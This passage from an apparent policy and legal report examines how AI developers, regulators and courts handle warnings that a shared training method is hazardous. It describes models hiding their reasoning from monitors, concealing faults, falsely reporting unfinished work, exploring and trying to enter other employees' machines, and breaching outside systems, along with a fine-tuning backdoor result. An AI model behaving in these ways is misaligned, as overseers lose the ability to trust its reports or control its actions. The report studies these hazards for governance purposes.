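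A pause by one company alone can have other benefits. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, said OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause could guide how companies handle later safety concerns. She argued that a pause should last long enough to meet a reasonable standard, rather than for a fixed period.

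That same August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause on its own most capable models unnecessary. Two careful companies can reach different conclusions about a shared hazard because their models and safeguards differ. But a developer that relies on its safeguards should test them against the specific hazard in the warning. Anthropic would not have discovered that its test environments had an internet connection through general confidence in its safeguards.

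### Proposals to pause together

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how developers could act jointly. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and have the others notified, and they would then pause related work. All of them would analyse the danger, add precautions and resume only after meeting a safety threshold.

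Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions. They could hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. Or the law could require them to test and pause. The proposal dealt with dangerous capabilities, but it also suits a hazardous training method. Developers could then pause only their use of that method and continue their other work.

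By summer 2026, the industry was debating a much broader slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. In September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

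Amodei published the most detailed plan. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his proposals for common safety standards, limits on the rate of progress, and negotiations with China and other authoritarian governments. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He also wanted independent evaluators to have offices, access badges and laptops inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

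Such evaluators could make a joint pause on a training method much more credible, because outsiders can see whether a company has released a model but not whether it has switched off a grader. A company may also be more willing to stop if someone independent can confirm that its rivals have stopped.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. Altman himself said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be.

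Bessent's objection is a serious one against a general slowdown, because a country might give up a lasting advantage. It matters less when a warning concerns one training method, especially if another method can replace it. If the hazard is real, a country that keeps using the method gets less reliable models, so it may gain little advantage over its competitors.

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

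### Competition law

Rivals that agree to hold back products take a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and concern for safety is not a dependable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Courts tend to be more tolerant of shared technical standards, which can benefit customers, but a joint decision to delay products looks more like a cartel limiting supply.

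Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of anything a company does by itself. A developer can publish the details of a hazard, announce that it has stopped using the technique, and explain what would lead it to start again. Its rivals can read this and make their own decisions. The companies should not discuss release dates or prices with each other, or promise each other to wait.

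The voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme therefore carries the least legal risk but gives developers the least assurance that others will pause. A common auditor doesn't remove the legal risk, because the companies would still have agreed to stop together. A law requiring the pause would largely solve the problem, since each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its competitors. Until there is one, developers that want a joint pause should ask the competition authorities about the arrangement before an emergency, because lawyers are unlikely to settle the question in the few days after a warning.

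### Patching or retraining

If the tests confirm the hazard, the developer needs a repair that will outlast the restriction. The Frontier Model Forum describes methods that alter a model's weights or training, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or making the model unlearn it. Other methods leave the model unchanged and add protections around it, such as classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers.

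A classifier is relatively quick to add. Anthropic trained the one for Fable 5 in less than three weeks and reports that it blocks the technique Amazon found in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The classifier leaves the underlying model unchanged, so someone may find another way to reach the same abilities. Even blocking 99% of attempts can be inadequate if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Anthropic argues that what gets through in this case is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

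This kind of patch suits a gap in safeguards against misuse, but it is much less suitable when training has taught the model to deceive, because the filter can only block what it recognises. A patch could also repeat the original mistake. If the developer retrains the model with a penalty for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide that reasoning better, as OpenAI's researchers found in 2025.

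Developers might also try to correct a model by fine-tuning it on good examples. That can help, but *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) reports a risk in small models. Poisoned data that had little effect by itself could create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, once the researchers added clean, contrasting data. The clean examples may teach the model when to behave normally, which makes the trigger more distinct. Developers therefore can't assume that bad data becomes harmless when good data outnumbers it, although the result doesn't show that clean data always makes matters worse or that larger models react in the same way.

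The more thorough repair is to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault, remove the cause and train again. Anthropic's later comparison of Mythos 5 with a model that had trained on more tasks about respecting boundaries suggests that a different final stage can noticeably improve behaviour. If the model inherited the fault from an older model's outputs, the developer must also replace that data, and may have to start from an earlier stage to get a clean checkpoint. The new model then needs the full set of safety tests, since retraining can introduce other faults.

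Whether to retrain a model or only patch it depends partly on how long it will remain in use. Suppose a confirmed hazard causes harm of 50 a week and a patch removes 90% of it, leaving 5. Retraining would remove the rest but take ten weeks and cost 100. If the model will be in use for a year, retraining prevents harm of 5 a week for the last 42 weeks, or 210 in total, and is worth the cost. If the developer plans to replace the model in 20 weeks, retraining prevents only 50 and isn't worth it. Even then, the developer should keep the old model's outputs out of its successor's training data, or the fault may return in a model without the patch.

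Faults in a test environment or its network settings are simpler to fix, because the developer doesn't have to change the weights. The developer still has to check whether any model learned unwanted behavior while the faults were present.

### When to resume

When the developer imposes the restriction, it should write down its conditions for resuming. After several weeks of delay, staff will be impatient and customers may be leaving, so weak evidence can start to look sufficient. Fixed conditions also protect the team that uses the technique from critics who keep asking for one more test. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also have a duty not to proceed while a model's risks are unacceptable.

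During a pause, a developer should be free to tighten its conditions for resuming, but someone outside the company should have to agree before it relaxes them. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows why. Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while the model was waiting for clearance under it. OpenAI had a fair reason to update the document, much of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But outsiders could not be sure whether the new standard would be stricter or just easier for Astra to meet.

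OpenAI proposed a more general condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about the risks of going ahead. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

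For a warning about a shared technique, a developer could use these conditions:

- The developer has found and removed the cause, or its credence that the hazard applies has fallen below the level at which the restriction is worth its cost.
- The repaired model passes the tests that the faulty one failed, and also new tests that the repair team has not seen.
- Models with a known, deliberately introduced fault still fail those tests.
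- Someone outside the team that uses the technique has examined the evidence and approved the decision.
- The developer has named the result or event that would bring the restriction back.

Replaying past failures is a good first step. Before redeploying one model inside the company, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. The test could show that the new monitoring worked better in familiar situations, but not how well it would work in new ones. It also did not show that the model itself had improved, since the monitoring only caught the misbehaviour.

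The number of tests should depend on how rare the fault was. If a model misbehaved in one of every 50 tests before the repair, 150 consecutive clean tests are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 2%. That shows only that the repair lowered the rate. To conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, a tenth of its old level, the developer needs about 1,500 consecutive clean tests.

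The restriction also needs a review date. If the evidence is still inconclusive on that date, the restriction should stay in place for a severe hazard unless the person responsible for warnings gives written reasons for lifting it. For a milder hazard, the restriction can end unless someone makes the case for keeping it. When the restriction begins, the developer should decide which of these defaults applies.

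It is safest to resume gradually, beginning with closely supervised work and a small group of users. A trial of 3,000 tasks will probably reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, but almost certainly not one that occurs once in a million. The developer should therefore continue the extra monitoring after the model returns to general use, until it has covered enough ordinary tasks to show whether the rarer fault is present.

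## What rules and promises require

A developer that restricts a technique because of a rival's warning usually does so by choice. Most rules on advanced AI cover harm that has already happened or dangerous abilities in a company's own models, and a warning about a shared technique may involve neither. The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to act on outside evidence. In the United States, state laws require developers to report certain incidents, and companies have also made their own promises.

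### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out in detail how a company can meet these duties throughout a model's life, including its development.

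Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

#### When a developer must reopen its safety case

Before selling a model in the EU, a signatory gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer that relies on reading its model's chain of thought could write that its justification fails if training has taught the model to leave things out of that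 chain of thought.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Examples include a condition it named in advance coming true, or a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model". The same applies if the developer learns something that undermines the external validity of its tests (how well they predict behaviour outside the test) or suggests that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

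A warning about a shared technique fits best under external validity, which doesn't require an incident first. If a reward method teaches models to hide their faults, a clean test result is weaker evidence that a model is safe. The Code requires only reasonable grounds, so the developer can't wait for proof that its own model has the problem. The developer could still argue that an experiment on a small or differently trained model does not materially undermine its case, and the Code gives no more exact standard of evidence for deciding this.

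The reference to similar models helps less than it seems to. The Code defines a similar model by its capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do), based on the information the signatory has. The definition doesn't mention training methods. Two leading models may count as similar because they are about equally capable, but a developer could call a much smaller model dissimilar even if it was trained with the same reward method. The developer may also not know whether its model shares the other's tendency to hide faults until it has done the investigation the warning calls for.

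The Code's definition of a near miss is close to the OECD's, but it covers only events that narrowly avoided becoming a serious incident. A small model that cheats on coding exercises in a laboratory probably would not qualify, since it was never likely to cause a serious incident.

A careful developer can avoid these difficulties through the conditions it writes under Measure 7.2. It could list "credible evidence, from any source, that a training method we use makes models conceal faults". Once a rival published such evidence, the condition would be met and the developer would have to update its report. If it wrote only "our model conceals faults", it would not have to update the report until it had proved the fault in its own model. Companies draft these conditions themselves and have little reason to choose the stricter version, so the AI Office should press for that version when it reads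 the reports.

The Model Report must also describe the limits of each safeguard. The Code's examples include the risk that training on instances of bad behaviour may make later ones harder to identify, which is very close to OpenAI's 2025 warning.

#### What the developer must then do

An update requires a new round of risk assessment. The developer identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Under the Code, 20 business days is considered enough time for most model evaluations. The Code sets no fixed deadline for the update, which must be completed within "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of the grounds for it. The developer must normally send the update to the AI Office within five business days of formally approving it. A signatory must also provide an updated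 report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

Measure 1.3 applies to the company's safety framework, which describes how it manages risk across all its models. A signatory must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. A warning about one reward method might affect a single Model Report, but a warning that a whole type of safety test is unreliable would probably affect the framework too.

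Signatories must also look for outside information. Under Measure 3.1 they gather evidence relevant to each risk, and the suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases and expert interviews. Under Measure 9.1 they review research papers, police and media reports, and social media for information about serious incidents. A signatory therefore could not easily excuse missing a well-known paper by saying that nobody had sent it.

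Measure 4.2 can require a developer to stop. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The developer decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, but it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including errors in its tests and the chance that safeguards fail. Doubts raised by a credible warning should therefore count against going ahead, even if no one has been hurt yet.

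#### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code's fixed reporting deadlines, in Measure 9.3, apply only after something has gone seriously wrong.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
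| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The initial report can be incomplete, and under the Code's preamble, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

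This table doesn't cover hazards that have harmed nobody. The EU AI Act has the same limit. According to its *Recital 115*, the duty to report begins when the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident". Companies must include patterns of near misses in their incident reports only if they are plausibly connected to the incident.

### How the EU enforces these duties

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, the office can demand documents, obtain access to models, and require companies to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, which may delay action over faults in older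 models.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into outside organisations' systems that summer. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient.

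Constantin also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it has an exemption for research. The dispute matters for warnings about shared techniques, since many hazards arise in training and testing, before a model is on sale. The Code covers development, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may be unable to fine a developer for ignoring a warning about an unreleased model. The developer's case for exemption weakens once it sells the model, because a fault that training put into the weights is then on the market too.

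It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make the required severity entirely clear. If the threshold is uncertain for actual security incidents, a developer is unlikely to treat a warning alone as reportable.

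The AI Office may still hear about a warning that a developer has ignored. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office could then use its power to demand documents, and the developer would have to show what it did with the warning.

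### State laws in the United States

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
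- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

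A developer must report deception even if it has harmed nobody, so this part of the definition comes closest to covering a hazard. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour, so the receiving developer has nothing to report from a rival's experiment or from its own attempt to reproduce the result. But if a look-back review found that one of its models had misled the company's monitors during ordinary work, the developer would have to judge whether the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. Hiding a shortcut in a coding task probably would not meet that threshold, but hiding an attempt to switch off the model's monitoring might.

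Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives California's reporting deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. Because the period starts with discovery, a developer that never searches its records may never have to report. This gives developers a reason not to search, unless another rule or their own policy requires it.

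California may also learn of some hazards from developers' own risk assessments. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a warning leads to such an assessment, the state should receive its conclusions even if no incident has occurred.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that an amendment signed in March aligned some of its key definitions with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" and a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer is therefore unlikely to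 have to report a rival's paper in New York either.

The usual reporting deadline in New York is 72 hours. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that described the Act before it was amended, says the period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If that is still the rule, a slow internal decision can postpone the deadline, as it can for an emerging safety issue in European drug regulation. A developer should therefore set a time limit for deciding whether an event is reportable.

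Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. For hazards that have caused no harm, audits may be more useful than incident reports because an auditor can examine how a company handled warnings, if that is part of what the auditor agrees to check.

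### Company frameworks and the White House accord

A company's published promises can have legal force. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and California has a similar rule. A developer that promises to investigate every credible outside warning may therefore be penalized if it doesn't. Because developers can avoid that risk by not making the promise, these laws may encourage companies to write vaguely.

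The large companies' frameworks mainly concern what their models can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It treats a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for further research, without a threshold of the same kind. A warning that a reward method makes models hide their faults raises doubts about the tests that showed a model to be below these thresholds, though it doesn't put the model over any of them. A developer that takes its thresholds seriously should therefore repeat those tests.

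Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It may also consider telling other organisations. This wording leaves the company a lot of discretion, and it applies to dangerous models, not to hazardous training methods.

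Anthropic's policy, revised in February 2026, relies more than before on regular public reports about risk. Such reports can cover training faults, as Anthropic showed that spring when it disclosed that graders had seen its models' reasoning. They would also be a suitable place to explain what the company did about a rival's warning.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, may eventually add something more specific. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The safety teams and auditors could handle a warning, but the December commitments do not specify what they must do with one. The January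 standards could specify this, for instance by requiring a written decision on every credible warning about a technique the company uses.

### One warning under all the rules

Suppose a rival publishes good evidence on January 11, 2027 that a certain reward method makes models conceal their faults. The developer is a large American company that has signed the EU Code. It used the same method to train a model that it sells in Europe and uses internally.

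On the day of publication, the developer does not have to report to anyone. As a signatory of the Code, it must take the evidence into account when it assesses its model's risks. On January 15 it confirms from its records that it used the method. This gives it much stronger reason to believe its Model Report is unsound. If its safety case relied on the model to disclose its faults, it should start an update.

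On February 1 the developer finds that its model has repeatedly misled the company's monitors during ordinary work, and decides the same day that this materially increases a catastrophic risk. The developer must notify New York within 72 hours, by February 4, and California within 15 days, by February 16. If someone were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

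The EU deadline is looser because no serious incident has happened. If the developer begins new evaluations on February 1 and spends 20 business days on them, it finishes on February 26. If it approves the updated report that day, the AI Office must normally receive it by March 5. In the meantime, Measure 4.2 lets the developer keep selling or using the model only if it can still justify the risks as acceptable.

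On March 10 the developer learns that the model has seriously breached another company's systems. The developer must now send the AI Office an initial report by March 15. California and New York may not require another report. If the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, it might count as a critical safety incident only if it involved further deception of the developer.

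| What the developer knows | EU AI Office | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival has published the evidence | No immediate report, but the developer must consider the evidence | No report | No report |
| It used the same method | Updated Model Report if the evidence materially undermines its safety case | No report | No report |
| Its model deceived its monitors in ordinary work | Updated Model Report within a reasonable time | 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | 72 hours, on the same condition |
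| Its model seriously breached an outside company's systems | 5 days | Only if the event meets the state's definition | Only if the event meets the state's definition |

The states therefore have shorter deadlines for deception, but of the three, only the EU requires any response before the developer finds a fault in its own model. A company that has not signed the Code would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but it would have more freedom to choose how.

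### Telling customers and other developers

None of these reports has to go to the developer's customers. However, the AI Act requires the developer to give businesses that build products on its model up-to-date documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. If the developer confirms that the model hides faults, it should add this to the documentation, since a business that relies on the model to check its own work could otherwise be badly misled. The duty is much less clear while the hazard is only suspected. Ordinary users are not entitled to this documentation.

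Signatories of the Code must publish summaries of their Model Reports and of any updates, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information. A customer might therefore learn that the developer has revised its safety case without learning which training method caused the problem.

California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Once a developer has good evidence that a model leaves things out of its readable reasoning, it should stop describing that reasoning as a dependable safeguard and correct earlier statements that customers may still rely on. The prohibition does not require developers to announce every hazard they hear of.

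The Code and the state laws do not require a developer to warn its competitors, even if it knows that they use the same method. The Code's preamble encourages companies to share information relevant to systemic risk, and the Frontier Model Forum gives its members a voluntary way to do so. If a developer that receives a warning reproduces the hazard and finds that it is worse in larger models, it can lawfully keep that result to itself, apart from what it must tell regulators, so the rival that issued the warning may never learn that it was confirmed.

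The AI Office could remove trade secrets from one developer's report and describe the hazard to all the other signatories. They would then have to consider it, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories, when identifying their models' risks, to take account of relevant information that the office sends them or publishes. European drug regulators do something similar when they extend an inquiry to other medicines in the same class. The Code does not oblige the AI Office to pass on such information, and the office must respect the confidentiality of what companies submit.

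A law could go further and require developers to report the hazard itself. Companies might object that regulators would receive too many doubtful claims, and EMA has had to discourage unnecessary notifications for that reason. The duty could begin only when a developer has confirmed that it uses the technique and has either reproduced the hazard or found signs of the hazard in its records. That would exclude most weak warnings. But it might also make companies reluctant to investigate, so the law would need to require at least a basic search of their records after a credible warning.

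## Who pays if the warning was right

A developer that ignored a warning may have to explain why in court, even if it complied with every reporting rule. Tort law lets people claim compensation for harm from whoever is legally responsible, and it applies to AI companies without any special statute. In a US lawsuit, the claimant's lawyers can demand internal documents, including the warning and anything staff wrote about it.

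Suppose a rival publishes good evidence in March 2027 that a reward method teaches models to report work they haven't done. A developer uses the same method but doesn't look into the evidence. In June a landlord relies on the developer's model to run a boiler's safety checks. The model skips a check and reports that the boiler passed, and leaking carbon monoxide injures a tenant.

### Negligence in the United States

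To win a negligence claim, the tenant has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage for which courts award compensation.

The duty of care is the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury generally has to take reasonable care. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the duty is much narrower for harm that is only financial or emotional. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauded a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

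A breach is a failure to take reasonable care, and a warning matters because negligence law requires people to guard only against harm they could foresee. Under Judge Learned Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose checking for the fault and fixing it would cost $200,000, and the fault, if present, would cause $20 million of harm. Before the rival's paper, the developer might reasonably have put the chance of this fault at 0.1%. The expected loss was then $20,000, too little to justify the work. If the paper raises that estimate to 5%, the expected loss is $1 million, and skipping the work is careless.

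Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and they don't have to do this arithmetic. A company that has read a credible warning is in a different situation from one that hasn't.

The developer can reply that the paper concerned someone else's model. US courts usually admit evidence of other accidents only if the circumstances were substantially similar, although they tend to be less strict when the evidence is used only to show that the defendant knew of a danger. The reply is stronger if the developer compared the two training methods at the time and wrote down why the result didn't apply to its own model. If it never made the comparison, jurors may suspect it deliberately avoided finding out.

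The developer might also point out that every other company kept using the method, which is relevant evidence but not a full defence. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision by Judge Learned Hand. Two tugs were towing coal barges in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Forecasters had broadcast a warning, but the tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains never heard it. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owners responsible, because receivers were cheap and a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

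The masters had no means of receiving the forecast, and the owners were at fault for not providing the equipment. An AI company that assigns nobody to read safety research is in much the same position as those owners.

Causation is harder to prove. The tenant must show that she would probably have escaped injury if the developer had responded to the warning with reasonable care. Suppose a proper test would have had an 80% chance of detecting the fault, the developer a 90% chance of then repairing the model before June, and the repair a 90% chance of preventing the accident. The chance that a careful response would have prevented the injury is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%. That is enough, because a civil claimant only has to show that causation is more likely than not. If the test would have had only a 50% chance of detecting the fault, the chance of preventing the injury falls to about 40%,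 and the claim could fail even though the developer was careless.

Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, argues that this requirement will protect careless developers, because AI models are too opaque for anyone to trace how a missing test led to a particular failure. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when strict proof would defeat a whole category of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Judges also tend to accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. An ignored warning could therefore help the tenant prove causation as well as breach, but she can't count on it, because much depends on the judge.

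If an injured person sues the developer and wins, her compensation would cover medical bills, lost income and pain. Courts can add punitive damages, which punish a defendant for reckless indifference to other people's safety. A developer that knew of a serious risk and did nothing is more likely to owe these than one that made an honest mistake.

### Whether a model is a product

The tenant might also sue under product liability law. She would have to show that the model was defective, but for some kinds of defect she wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. US courts developed this law for physical goods, and they haven't settled whether it covers software.

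The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She said a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

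This distinction could matter for a warning about a training method. A reward method that teaches a model to invent safety checks looks like a design defect. But the false report about the boiler is a statement, and the developer would argue that product liability law doesn't cover statements.

*Garcia* will not produce a ruling from a higher court unless someone reopens it. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Fortune reports that the companies also settled with other families and that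 the filings contained no admission of liability. The ruling is therefore one trial court's view at an early stage, and other judges do not have to follow it.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a claim that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this is good evidence of a breach, because the company was already using the precaution elsewhere. OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness.

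*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and that lawyers filed four more in October that they expect to join them. A ruling there on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect many families. But Courthouse News reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss or pause a related case, over a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. State and federal courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

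Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated some of their features as products or parts of products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the court in *Garcia* applied the federal judge's reasoning to a chatbot. Under this approach, courts examine particular design features and don't have to decide whether all software is a product. Google opposes extending product liability to chatbots and, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), argued in May 2026 that their changing outputs are not suitable targets for such claims.

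A claimant may be able to win by proving negligence instead of product liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. Product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes a product, so it doesn't cover harm from stolen weights or from a model the developer uses only internally. Someone injured by an unreleased model that escaped from its test environment would have to rely on negligence.

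AI companies have mostly answered these claims by saying that they were careful. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. OpenAI has come closer to that in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But that argument concerns a user's intentions. A developer would find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen a fault in its own training method after a rival had published the evidence.

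### Warning customers after the sale

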